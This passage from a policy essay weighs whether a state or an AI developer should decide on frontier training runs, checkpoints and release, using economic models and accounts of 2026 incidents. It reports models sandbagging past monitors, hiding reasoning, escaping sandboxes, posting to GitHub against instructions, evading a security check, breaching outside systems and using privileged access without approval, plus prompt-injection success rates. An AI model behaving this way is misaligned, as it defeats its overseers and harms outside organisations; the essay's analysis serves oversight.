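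Tests of safeguards become less useful in the same way. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra resisted 99.79 per cent of attacks in the company's own test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 15 would have about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. On 1,810 attacks selected by Gray Swan, a company that builds attack tools, the estimated chance over 15 attempts was 8.5 per cent, even with Astra's safeguards on. Ordinary mistakes also affect test results. OpenAI corrected some of Astra's medical scores 19 days after the release because it had run the test with the wrong settings.

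A more troubling source of error is a model that recognises a test and behaves differently. OpenAI searches Astra's written reasoning for signs that the model is working out how it will be graded or monitored, but this catches only what the model writes down, and Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose (sandbagging), it could do so without the monitors noticing. OpenAI points out that the sandbagging findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring, so they show that Astra is able to do this but not whether it ever would unprompted.

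Extra attempts don't help against sandbagging, because a model that is deliberately holding back will fail 300 attempts as readily as 20. OpenAI's 2025 framework proposes either finding an elicitation method that overcomes sandbagging or assuming a cautious upper limit for the model's ability. The second option leads to more false positives but helps avoid a false negative. Sandbagging probably affects forecasts from small training runs less, because small models are less able to recognise a test.

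A test result also applies only to the version the developer tested, and later RL can add skills or change the model's behaviour. Astra did well in several tests of whether it respects limits. In one, which OpenAI built after Astra's training finished, Astra tried to get round a restriction in 19 per cent of cases, compared with 64 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6.1 Astra, whose release OpenAI scrapped within weeks, sometimes acted without permission.

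Tests that a developer builds after training are more convincing, because nobody can have trained the model to pass them. If a regulator announced its tests well in advance, developers would train their models on similar tasks, deliberately or not, and the results would gradually become less informative. Keeping some tests secret or writing new ones for each model would help, but then the developer could not know beforehand exactly what its model has to pass.

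### How often developers test

Early company policies set testing intervals by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in method. Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, called for tests after every fourfold increase and at least every three months. OpenAI's December 2023 draft called for tests before, during and after training, often enough to catch any significant change. It included tests whenever effective compute had more than doubled and after every major algorithmic breakthrough.

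These intervals leave long gaps within a single run. If the developer tests each time the compute used doubles, and the last test comes at the end of the run, the test before it comes when only half the compute has been used. With a fourfold interval, it comes when only a quarter has been used. In a 100-day run at a steady speed, the last gap between tests would be 50 days under the first rule and 75 under the second.

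Anthropic meant its tests to leave a buffer, so that a model which passed would stay below the threshold until the next test, even with six times the effective compute. In October 2024, it acknowledged that it had not explicitly designed the tests in one domain to establish this buffer, and that its techniques could not give confident predictions of that kind. It had relied on observation and rough estimates, which it thought adequate while abilities were improving smoothly. Checkpoint testing is therefore safe only if someone can forecast what will happen between tests, though over a much shorter range than a decision made before training requires.

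The same review disclosed that Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The company then extended the interval to six months so that testers would not have to rush elicitation. Anyone who writes testing intervals into law will face the same trade-off, since frequent tests catch a change sooner but rushed tests produce more false negatives.

Neither company now relies mainly on a compute interval. OpenAI's 2025 framework requires tests of every covered model before deployment, but it covers a checkpoint during development only if the company's forecasts and threat models suggest a severe risk before release. This is somewhat circular, because a test at that stage is most valuable when the forecast is wrong, and a wrongly reassuring forecast means that nobody has to run it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports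 that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026 and bringing safeguards in earlier. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company now requires stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but doesn't name an interval. OpenAI's September guidelines on RL runs tie the evidence to a decision instead of a date.

Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and the riskier ones it uses internally. It also publishes a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than any it has already analysed. The 30 days start only when Anthropic makes that determination, so the model may already have had the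 relevant ability for some time.

### Two findings that came late

In early August 2026, OpenAI tested Astra while still developing it. On the night of 6 August, the company concluded that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the higher of the two thresholds in its framework. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had released its first model at the lower level, High, only that February.

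OpenAI at first said only that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level. It confirmed that Astra had on 1 September, after more tests and after experts had watched the model break through the defences of a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. For more than three weeks before that, someone had to decide, on incomplete evidence, what work on the model could continue. OpenAI decided that the suspicion was enough to stop any internal work on Astra that didn't meet its stricter security rules. It accepted the risk of a false positive, which would have caused some delay.

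In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it was still rewriting the framework twelve days after tests raised the possibility that one had. The government learned of the delay to Astra from OpenAI, and a White House official described the disclosure as voluntary in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

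The other case concerns what a model does rather than what it can do. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a general-purpose model built to work alone for very long periods, which some of the company's staff used under monitoring. The model then misbehaved in ways that OpenAI's tests before deployment had missed. On one task, it was told to post results only to an internal Slack channel. The task's public rules called for posting on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and the model got past its restrictions and posted there. On another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions and disguised its activity from a security check that had blocked it.

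Earlier models had given up when they met such a barrier. The new one worked on the GitHub problem for an hour before it found a way through, so a half-hour test would have ended before the escape. Some failures also get worse as tasks get longer. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering instructions over long stretches of work. A developer can run longer tests, but a test as long as the real work is hardly different from letting the model do the work.

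OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews the whole course of a task. It then replayed a small set of the original cases. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low in severity. It saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks between restoring limited access and its report of 20 July. This is the company's own account, and OpenAI concedes that a replay never reproduces the original conditions exactly. Still, the episode makes a good case for gradual deployment, because OpenAI built its most useful tests from failures it had already seen and could not have run them at an earlier checkpoint.

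### Harm while the evidence comes in

A developer can learn from a model's failures, but other people may suffer the consequences. The upload to GitHub was a small matter, yet OpenAI could not undo it. Although the company closed the submission quickly, other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cite the method.

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was much more serious. It happened while OpenAI was testing the hacking skill of its agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. METR, which investigated the incident, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. As part of the test procedure, OpenAI had switched off the safeguards it uses in its products, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, and the company believes those safeguards would have prevented the breach. Removing a model's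 refusals, adding tools and allowing more time all make a test less likely to miss a dangerous capability, but they also make the test itself more dangerous.

Other incidents happened during training or internal evaluation, including the entry into Australian government websites and the escape of 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the live internet. Infocom describes months of incidents in which models broke into outside systems to look for answers to their training tasks. The known damage is limited, but the affected organisations had not agreed to take part in a test.

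These events also moved much faster than any testing schedule. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face incident with its newer monitoring, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their sandbox. That was more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. In the September incident, the live system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. OpenAI later acknowledged that at the time of the July breach it was not monitoring every training and test run that used tools. Someone watching the run has hours to act, whereas a test every three months would not help.

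OpenAI announced in October that it would train its most advanced models without access to the open internet, using stored copies of web pages and simulated sites. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models' access two weeks earlier. Infocom reports some doubts about how practical isolation is. An OpenAI security engineer had explained that thousands of researchers build and change the training environments, which need many tools and resources. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, and questioned whether the benefit would justify that burden for a company acting alone.

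Isolation during training does not restrict a model once it is in internal use. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's staff can then give it access to the wider internet, company messages, code and infrastructure. When OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misconduct as GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still sometimes used privileged access without clear approval.

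Anthropic describes a worse possibility, in which a model that a developer relies on heavily interferes with how the developer trains its successors, or with the evidence about whether they are safe. Tests of later checkpoints might then show no problems because an earlier model had tampered with the tests. Nobody has shown this happening in practice, but the possibility is a reason not to treat internal use as harmless just because the public has no access.

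Company rules cover internal use unevenly. The risk procedures in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to models the company has deployed externally, and to internal models only in some cases, where a model might circumvent oversight. OpenAI's other main policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, addresses misaligned models in internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls this a great improvement on the 2023 draft, but objects that the 2025 text doesn't specify how sure the company must be that its safeguards work.

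Theft is another danger, regardless of how the model behaves. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and each checkpoint is a file containing them. A thief who copies the file gets the model without the monitoring and filters that run on the developer's computers, and the developer cannot withdraw the copy. Anthropic's policy therefore recommends precautions against theft at every weapons-related threshold. For models that could help a well-resourced team develop new biological or chemical weapons, it suggests security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. That level is meant to stop most operations by the most capable state hackers.

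Here too, a model's weights can be exposed before tests show what the model can do. OpenAI announced stronger protection for the weights of its more capable models on 7 August, after tests had suggested what Astra could do. Astra's weights already existed by then. Testing can also add to the exposure, because outside assessors need access to checkpoints. OpenAI said it would recommend security controls to the partners who run its riskier tests, and it now encrypts Astra's checkpoints.

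### Which questions can wait

Some questions about a frontier model can't be answered well until the model exists, but others can be answered earlier, and waiting to answer those only allows more time for harm to occur.

| Question | Best evidence | When it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Can the model carry out a dangerous task? | Checkpoint tests with strong elicitation | Before release, but after theft or internal misuse is possible |
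| Does it keep to its instructions over days of work? | Long, monitored internal use | Before release, but perhaps after it has reached outside systems |
| Can outside users defeat the safeguards? | Attacks on the finished model with its safeguards on | Before release |
| Will the training and test environments hold? | Mock attacks on those environments | Before the run, if someone carries them out then |
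| Are the weights safe from theft? | Security inspections and mock break-ins | Before there is anything worth stealing |

The last two questions are mostly about the developer's computers, so an inspector can investigate them before training without knowing exactly which skills the model will acquire. OpenAI has shown one way to do this by setting groups of AI agents to try to escape from its sandboxes before it moved training off the open internet. Infocom reports that the agents exposed a series of weaknesses.

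A mock attack shows how well an environment holds against existing models. The long-horizon model got through its sandbox in an hour, but the same sandbox had been good enough for its predecessors, which stopped trying. Whoever approves the environment for the next run has to assume that the new model will be more skilled and persistent than any available for the mock attack, and estimate by how much.

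## How to decide who should hold each decision

Tests on a real model give better evidence than forecasts, which is a reason to decide late. This does not settle who should decide, because either the state or the developer could wait for the same test. Economists have studied how to divide decisions within companies and between companies and regulators, and their work suggests five criteria: who has the information, who bears the harm, which steps are reversible, who can act in time, and who is accountable for mistakes.

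### Who has the information

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) separates formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. A superior can overrule a subordinate, but a superior who knows little about the matter will usually approve what the subordinate proposes, so the subordinate has the real authority. The paper is mainly about companies, and a developer does not work for the state, but an official who signs off on a developer's test reports without the means to check them is in much the same position as that superior.

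In their economic model, the two parties look into a set of possible projects. The superior finds out which is best with probability E, and the subordinate with probability e. The superior's favourite project is worth B to the superior. The subordinate's favourite is worth αB to the superior on average, where α is at most 1 and is higher the more their interests agree. Before the cost of investigating, a superior with formal authority can expect

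EB + (1 − E)eαB

because an informed superior chooses the best project and an uninformed one accepts the proposal. If the subordinate holds the authority, the superior can expect eαB + (1 − e)EB. Subtracting this from the first expression leaves

Ee(1 − α)B

Formal authority therefore matters only when both parties are informed and their interests diverge. With B = 10, α = 0.5 and e = 0.9, it is worth 0.45 to a superior who is informed 10 per cent of the time, and 2.7 to one who is informed 60 per cent of the time. By this measure, the state gains least from authority before training, when it has only a plan and a forecast. It gains more at a checkpoint, if its experts can run their own tests.

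The calculation treats E and e as fixed, but the choice of who decides also affects how hard each side looks for information. Aghion and Tirole find that a subordinate whom nobody can overrule makes more effort to become informed. They also find that when the superior has authority, a subordinate with sharply different interests shares less information, because a better-informed superior is more likely to overrule. A developer may therefore tell less to a state that can stop its training run than to one that can only advise. A state that takes authority over a decision should also take a right of access to the evidence.

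Approving whatever a subordinate proposes makes sense only if the superior can expect to gain something from the subordinate's favourite project, an assumption that fits frontier AI badly. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider the case where one of the projects would cause the superior a loss. An uninformed superior can then refuse to approve anything until the subordinate produces verifiable evidence that rules out the harmful project. A state can do the same while knowing much less than the developer, but it needs staff who can judge whether the evidence is good.

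*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares two options for a superior: delegating a decision to a better-informed party, or asking that party for its view and then deciding. Delegation is better for the superior as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the superior's uncertainty. Keeping a veto typically makes the superior worse off, unless the conflict is extreme.

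This counts against a state veto over release, but it may not apply here. A developer that would collect much of the benefit from a release and bear little of the harm from a catastrophe could well have an extreme conflict of interest with the public. Dessein's result also comes from a setting in which the decision-maker can choose any point along a range, as in setting a budget, and errors in either direction are equally bad. *Accept or Reject* reports a contrasting result and points to these features of the earlier work. A go/no-go decision has only two options, and releasing a dangerous model can be far worse than holding back a safe one.

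### Who bears the harm

A developer that expected to pay for all the damage its models did would have good reason to be careful, so the state could leave more decisions to it. Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) lists four factors that determine whether the threat of damages or direct regulation controls a risk better: whether the responsible party or the regulator knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay in full, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run.

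The developer's knowledge of its own model is a reason to rely on liability, which leaves the developer to judge how much care the model needs. The possibility of a catastrophe is a reason to regulate, because the harm could exceed the assets of even a large company, and victims of a cyberattack may be unable to sue the developer if they never find out which AI model the attacker used.

Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, works out how these weaknesses reduce care. A party that spends x on precautions causes an accident with probability p(x). If the accident does harm h, the total expected cost to society is x + p(x)h. The party itself has assets of y, and victims sue with probability q, so it chooses x to minimise

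x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

Suppose h = 300, y = 30 and q = 0.3. The party expects an accident to cost it 0.3 × 30 = 9, which is 3 per cent of the harm. Suppose also that the risk of an accident is 5 per cent and that each unit of spending halves it. The first unit prevents 7.5 of expected harm, the second 3.75, the third about 1.9 and the fourth about 0.9. Society benefits if the party buys three units, because each of them prevents more harm than it costs. But the party buys none, because the first would save it only about 0.2.

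Regulation has a different weakness in Shavell's model. The regulator cannot tell which parties pose the greatest risk, so it sets one standard suited to the average party. The most dangerous parties then take too little care and the safest take too much. This should matter less for frontier AI, because few companies build such models and officials can examine each one. Shavell concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally best, unless the threat of damages is too weak to add anything.

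By this criterion, the state should hold a decision when the possible harm far exceeds what the developer would pay. This applies most clearly to release. It also applies to starting a training run if the run itself could do great harm, but if the worst likely outcome is a wasted training budget, the developer can decide because it would lose its own money.

### Which steps are reversible

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered whether to develop a wilderness when the benefits of preserving it are uncertain. Because development is permanent, preserving the wilderness for now keeps both options open while more can be learned. This gives preservation an extra value, which they called quasi-option value.

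Publishing a model's weights is a similar choice. Suppose that publishing is worth 10 if the model is harmless and does 100 of damage if it is dangerous, and that the chance of danger is 5 per cent. Publishing now is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. A developer that waits until it knows which kind of model it has will publish only a harmless one, which is worth 9.5 on average. The information adds 5, so waiting is better unless the delay loses more than that. OECD's *Quasi-option value* points out that delay gains nothing if no further information can resolve the ignorance.

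That condition makes the argument much stronger for release than for the start of training. An official who refuses a training run may still learn something from other models, but most of the evidence about a model comes from training it. *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control* (Ottaviani and Wickelgren, 2023) analyzes this kind of decision. A regulator can block an activity at the outset, or let it begin, observe its effects and then decide whether to make the company undo it at a cost k. The activity is worth θ to society in a first period and nθ in a second, where θ is negative if the activity is harmful. The regulator learns θ only if the activity goes ahead, and it will later order a reversal only if the harm still to come, −nθ, exceeds k.

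For example, let θ be equally likely to be 4 or −6, and let n = 4. The activity does harm on average, at −1 in the first period. If the regulator allows it, half the time it yields another 16, and half the time the regulator pays k to end it. The total is −1 + 8 − 0.5k = 7 − 0.5k, so the trial is worthwhile if k is below 14. Above that, the regulator should block the activity at the outset. Ottaviani and Wickelgren prove that, in general, blocking in advance is right if and only if the activity is harmful on average and reversal costs more than some threshold. The threshold is higher when the effects are more uncertain or the second period is longer, because learning is then worth more.

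A developer can easily withdraw a frontier model until someone steals or publishes its weights. The rule therefore supports letting most training runs start and requiring a firm decision before release, as long as the developer can contain the model in the meantime.

A company can also deliberately make a decision harder to reverse. Ottaviani and Wickelgren give the example of Facebook, which began integrating its platform with WhatsApp's after buying it, making a later break-up harder. A developer could do something similar by making its engineers dependent on an unreleased model, or by promising the model to customers before the state has decided.

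The prospect of a late refusal can also deter a company from starting a project that would have been good for society on average. In some of these cases, the regulator does better to promise not to review the project again. The same prospect can lead a company to give up some profit to make its product safer, so that the regulator will not intervene.

### Who can act in time

Aghion and Tirole show that urgency tends to shift real authority to the subordinate. In this version of their model, the superior begins to investigate only when a proposal arrives, and every day of checking is a day without the project. Ignoring interest, the superior approves without any check if

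α/(1 − α) ≥ λT

where λ is the initial daily rate at which checking produces an answer, and T is the number of days for which the project would be useful. With α = 0.8 and λ = 0.5, the left side is 4, so the superior does not check any project with a useful life of eight days or less.

The worst outcome in this version is only a worthless project. An official who feared a catastrophe would take longer to decide, but a developer with thousands of idle chips will press for an answer, and the official may give one too soon. That pressure is greater under a licence than under a stop power, because only a licence makes the developer wait for a decision.

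In an emergency, even a diligent official may be too slow. During OpenAI's September incident, a person began reviewing the breach about 18 minutes after it happened, and a government department could hardly have responded faster from outside. In such a case, the order to halt a run has to come from the developer's staff or from state examiners working beside them. The state can still decide afterwards whether the run may resume.

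In what Aghion and Tirole call contingent delegation, the subordinate starts an activity without prior approval, and the superior can stop it later at a high cost. The superior therefore stops it only to prevent a large loss. A state whose only power over training was to stop it would probably also let smaller harms pass.

Evidence about a model also accumulates over time, so someone has to decide when there is enough. Henry and Ottaviani (2019), in *Research and the Approval Process*, study a company that pays for research, shows the results to an evaluator and wants approval. Each result raises or lowers q, the probability that the product is good. If approving a good product brings the evaluator 10 and approving a bad one costs 300, an evaluator who has to decide immediately will approve when

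10q ≥ 300(1 − q)

which means when q is at least about 0.968. If the company chooses when to make its one request, it stops its research as soon as q reaches that level. The evaluator approves but gains nothing on average, because at that point the expected benefit and the expected loss are equal.

An evaluator with the power to demand more research will set a higher standard. But the company pays for the research, so the evaluator tends to ask for too much, and the company gives up on some promising products. Henry and Ottaviani find that both sides do better if the evaluator announces a standard in advance and keeps to it. The best announced standard is more lenient than the one the evaluator would apply case by case.

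Henry and Ottaviani also find that society does better when the company controls the timing if research is expensive enough or delay harmful enough, because a demanding evaluator causes companies to abandon too many good products. When research is free and nobody minds waiting, a committed evaluator makes no errors, while company control lets too many harmful products through. If a few more weeks of testing a frontier model would cost a small fraction of what the training run cost, and a bad release would be a catastrophe, the conditions are probably closer to those that favour a state standard. However, Henry and Ottaviani assume that everyone sees the research results, which is not yet true of tests inside AI companies.

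### Who answers for mistakes

*Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) compares three ways of controlling a company developing a risky product. The law can make the company pay for harm, let an authority order the product off the market, or require approval before launch and allow withdrawal later. Without any of these, the company in the paper's model launches at once and never withdraws, because it earns the same from a good product as from a bad one.

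The best mix of liability with approval and withdrawal standards depends on how much of a good product's benefit goes to people other than the company. If most of the benefit stays with the company, the authority should set its standards at the ideal level and use liability to discourage excessive experimentation. If a large share goes to others, the company already has too little reason to experiment and liability would give it even less, so the authority should drop liability and apply lenient standards.

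This argument assumes that the company pays whatever the law demands, so it does not fit an AI developer that could never pay in full for a catastrophe. Such a developer could still use the argument to claim that state approval should protect it from later lawsuits, since its models bring large benefits to other people. Its inability to pay already shields it from most of the cost of a catastrophe, and protection from lawsuits would free it from paying the rest.

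In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans models research on two competing technologies with uncertain harms and finds that measures applied afterwards, particularly liability, do better than advance restrictions in most scenarios. This result depends critically on how large the potential harm is relative to the benefits. That qualification matters more for frontier AI than the general result, because proposals for state control target the largest harms.

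Responsibility should also follow real authority. Aghion and Tirole describe a growing view among legal specialists that liability should reflect who was really in control. If officials approve a developer's reports without checking them, the developer has made the decision, and a law that treated the approval as the state's own judgement would let the developer escape liability.

Officials can also be biased, toward refusing approval. In Henry and Ottaviani's account, the evaluator can be too strict because it ignores what the company gains from approval. An agency that is blamed for a disaster but gets no credit for useful models would have the same tendency. Requiring the agency to publish its reasons and allowing the developer to appeal would at least make a bad refusal easier to notice.

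### An illustrative example

The five criteria can conflict, and simple numbers help show when one outweighs another. The numbers are illustrative and are not estimates for any real model.

A training run costs 1. The model is worth 10 to society if it is safe and the developer releases it. Five per cent of runs produce a dangerous model. A dangerous model does harm H before release, for example by breaking into outside systems, and a further 300 if the developer releases it. A test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of safe ones.

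| Model | Test flags it | Test clears it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 4.0% | 1.0% | 5% |
| Safe | 9.5% | 85.5% | 95% |
| Total | 13.5% | 86.5% | 100% |

The developer keeps half of the benefit and bears 3 per cent of the harm, so it gains 5 from a safe release and loses 9 from a dangerous one. If the test flags a model, the chance that it is dangerous is 4/13.5, or about 30 per cent. The developer still has an expected gain of 3.52 − 2.67 = 0.85 from releasing the model, so it goes ahead, although society's expected loss is about 82. The developer would hold the model back if it bore more than about 4 per cent of the harm.

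A state that decides only before training has to assume that the developer will release the model whatever the test result. The run is then worth −1 + 9.5 − 0.05 × (H + 300) = −6.5 − 0.05H. This is negative for any H, so the state refuses the run and the result is 0.

A state that decides at release lets the run go ahead and blocks any model the test flags. The run costs 1, society gains 10 in 85.5 per cent of cases and loses 300 in 1 per cent, and in 5 per cent of cases it suffers H before the decision. The expected value is

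−1 + 8.55 − 3 − 0.05H = 4.55 − 0.05H

This is better than refusing the run until H reaches 91.

If the state can also apply the test at a checkpoint, when half of H is still to come, and stop a flagged run there, 4 per cent of runs cause half of H and 1 per cent cause all of it. The expected harm before release is therefore 0.03H. The run's expected value is 4.55 − 0.03H, so allowing it is better than refusing it as long as H is below about 152.

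| Who decides | H = 20 | H = 100 | H = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer at every point | −7.50 | −11.50 | −16.50 |
| State before training only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| State at release only | 3.55 | −0.45 | −5.45 |
| State at checkpoint and release | 3.95 | 1.55 | −1.45 |

When H is 20, nearly all the danger comes from release, and adding the checkpoint decision gains the state only 0.40. When H is 100, the run is worth having only with the checkpoint decision. When H is 200, so much harm occurs before anyone has a test result that it is best not to train.

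The row for a state that decides only before training depends heavily on the developer's 3 per cent share of the harm. If the share were 5 per cent, the developer would hold back flagged models without being told to. With H at 20, the state could then allow the run and get 3.55, the same as if it controlled release. A fairly small increase in the developer's share can therefore replace a veto, provided that the developer tests honestly and could pay that share.

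### Costs already spent

Suppose H is 20 again but the test catches only half of the dangerous models. Of all runs, 2.5 per cent are dangerous and pass the test, and 85.5 per cent are safe and pass. A state deciding at release expects a benefit of 8.55 and a harm of 0.025 × 300 = 7.5 from releasing the models that pass. It releases them because the expected net gain is 1.05.

By then, the developer has spent 1 on training, and the run has done expected harm of 0.05 × 20 = 1. Refusing to release the model would recover neither, so the official deciding on release is right to ignore both. But counted from the beginning, the run is worth 1.05 − 1 − 1 = −0.95, so a state that could have refused before training should have done so. Officials who decide late can therefore be right each time and still approve models that were not worth training.

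With H at 20, this happens whenever the test catches between about 43 and 56 per cent of dangerous models. Above that range the run is worth starting, and below it the state will refuse even the models that pass, so a developer that foresees the refusal will not start. At a catch rate of 50 per cent, the power to stop a run at a checkpoint raises the value of the run only from −0.95 to −0.70, so the run is still not worth starting.

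Ottaviani and Wickelgren find the same gap. With n = 4 and a reversal cost of 20, their regulator would let an activity continue after it turned out to be worth −3 in the first period, because the remaining harm of 12 is less than the cost of ending it. In hindsight, the regulator should have blocked it at the outset.

*Dollars, Sense, and Sunk Costs* (Northcraft and Wolf, 1984) examines how money already spent on a business project changes the expected return on the remaining costs. A project that will cost 10 and bring in 11 offers a return of 10 per cent at the start. Once the company has spent 8, spending the remaining 2 will still bring in 11. Even if bad news then cuts the expected income to 3, the company should finish the project, although it would not have started one that cost 10 and brought in 3.

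By the same arithmetic, refusal becomes harder to justify as a frontier run approaches release, even before the developer begins to lobby. Late refusals do happen, as when OpenAI scrapped GPT-6.1 Astra, but they require evidence bad enough to outweigh the value of a nearly finished product. A state that expects to have only weak tests at release therefore has reason to want a say at the start too. In the example, a state that holds all three decisions could refuse, for a payoff of 0, or proceed, for a payoff of 4.55 − 0.03H. Choosing the better option gives it 3.95, 1.55 and 0 for the three values of H in the table.

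### What the example omits

The example assumes that officials always act correctly on the test result and decide immediately. If they mistakenly released one flagged model in ten, the value of state authority at release would fall by about 1.1, and refusing to train would become the better choice once H exceeded 69 instead of 91. If delay reduced the benefit from the models they released by a tenth, the threshold for H would be about 74.

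It also includes only the benefits of the finished model. Researchers can learn from a run how to build later models more safely, even if nobody releases this one. If those lessons were worth 2, every row of the table except refusal before training would gain 2. At H = 100, a state that decided only at release would then do better than one that refused the run.

Refusal is worth 0 only if nobody else trains the same model. Suppose that H is 20 and that, if the state refuses, a rival beyond its reach would train an equivalent model with probability r and release it whatever the test showed. The rival's release is worth −7.5, so refusal is worth −7.5r. With the weaker test, the permitted run is worth −0.95, so refusal becomes the worse choice once r exceeds about 13 per cent. This holds only if the rival would not train its model when the first developer went ahead. If the rival would train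 in either case, its harm is the same whether or not the state refuses, and refusal remains the better choice.

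## Giving the state the decision to start training

In the numerical example, a state that decided before training could only allow or refuse the run. A real permit can also set conditions, and most published designs depend on them. Anderljung and colleagues, who made an early case for licensing development as well as deployment, list precautions to apply before a run, including a risk assessment, the best available alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as its developer intends), and no large jumps in ability from one generation of models to the next. They call such practices nascent. Belfield describes how a government's role could grow from receiving notice of a large run, to receiving a risk assessment, to requiring its approval for the run, and only the last of these gives the state the decision.

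A limit on jumps in compute is the easiest of these precautions to write into a permit. If each new model may use at most three times the compute of the last one the regulator has tested, a developer that wants ten times as much needs at least three steps. Forecasts should also be more reliable over a threefold increase than over a thousandfold one. The limit would not prevent a jump in capability that came from a better training method.

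### What brings a run before the regulator

*Certified Safe* (2024) is a detailed design for approval regulation in the United States, covering any model that a developer plans to train with compute above a large threshold. ControlAI, a campaign group, proposes requiring a licence for training runs above 10^25 operations. The cluster of 100,000 chips in the earlier example would pass that threshold in about 70 hours, so the licence would cover every serious frontier run and many smaller ones.

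Anthropic used the same figure in a June 2026 policy framework but added a financial test. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, the rules would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic proposed reviewing the criteria at least once a year and eventually replacing compute with a measure of capability.

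A developer can avoid a compute threshold by splitting a training run or shrinking it. Adding a model's training compute to that of the earlier models it was built from addresses splitting a run into successive stages, but not training several separate models and making them work together. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that powerful systems already combine several models with other software, and that their abilities depend increasingly on that software and on the computing power used to run them.

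A developer can shrink a training run slightly and get nearly the same model. On the loss curve used earlier, a run with 1,000 units of compute reaches a loss of 0.800. With 900 units it reaches 0.803, and with 500 units it reaches 0.815. Since a developer could trim its run to just below the threshold, the regulator has to set the threshold well below the size of the runs it worries about.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead apply the law to large AI developers, much as American law regulates financial firms and insurers, whose products also change quickly. If training permits used that test, a company could not avoid needing one by shrinking a training run. But the test could miss new companies. Under Anthropic's June criteria, a company that earned little and spent $600 million a year on research could train a model with 10^26 operations and still be exempt, because it would meet the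 compute test but not the financial one. A rule that applied when a developer met either test would cover that company. It would also cover rich companies whose runs are small, but they could file a short declaration.

None of these triggers works against a developer that hides a training run. *Certified Safe* therefore recommends research on tracking and detecting compute use, along with stronger protection for industry whistleblowers.

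### What the developer files

Under *Certified Safe*, the regulator must grant a Training Authorization before training begins. The first column below lists the four things the authorization specifies. The other two columns suggest how officials could use them.

| Contents of the authorization | How officials could check it | Condition they could attach |
|---|---|---|
| Details of the model | Compare its size, data and compute with one another | A ceiling on compute, or limits on dangerous data |
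| A timeline for training | Compare it with the chips the developer has reserved | Dates for tests, and a date when permission expires |
| Estimates of how the model's abilities will progress | Repeat the forecast from the small runs | A duty to pause if a checkpoint exceeds the estimate |
| Verification of agreed safety and security measures | Inspect the systems and try to break in | No start until the developer fixes the faults |

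The estimates are useful even when they are wrong. Suppose the developer expects its model to complete 10 per cent of a set of hacking tasks after a quarter of the run, 20 per cent after half and 30 per cent at the end. If the halfway checkpoint completes 35 per cent, the regulator knows the forecast was wrong while half the compute is still unused. It can act without first agreeing with the developer on what level of skill is dangerous. *Certified Safe* recommends estimating capabilities at checkpoints to find out how unpredictable training is and how well anyone can manage it.

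Once the state approves training, the model trains under monitoring while the regulator and the developer jointly write a Certification Basis and a plan for meeting it. The regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer designs experiments to show that the model meets each one. The experiments take place after training, and if the model satisfies every requirement, the regulator issues a deployment card that sets the conditions of legal use, along with instructions for keeping the model safe afterwards.

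This order means the developer starts spending before it knows exactly what it will have to prove. But if the regulator announced every test at the start, the developer could train the model to pass them. A sensible compromise would put the broad requirements in the Training Authorization and leave the particular tests until later.

*Certified Safe* lists five difficulties with its own scheme. Developers might deploy a model without permission, for example inside the company. Nobody has a complete list of requirements that would guarantee a model is ready, or reliable experiments for showing that a model meets each one. The compute threshold may fail to exclude safe models, and the process could slow American innovation. Requiring permission before training helps most with the first difficulty, whether or not anyone can forecast the model's dangers, because a regulator that has authorized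 a training run knows to expect a model and can ask where it is if the developer never applies to deploy it.

### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

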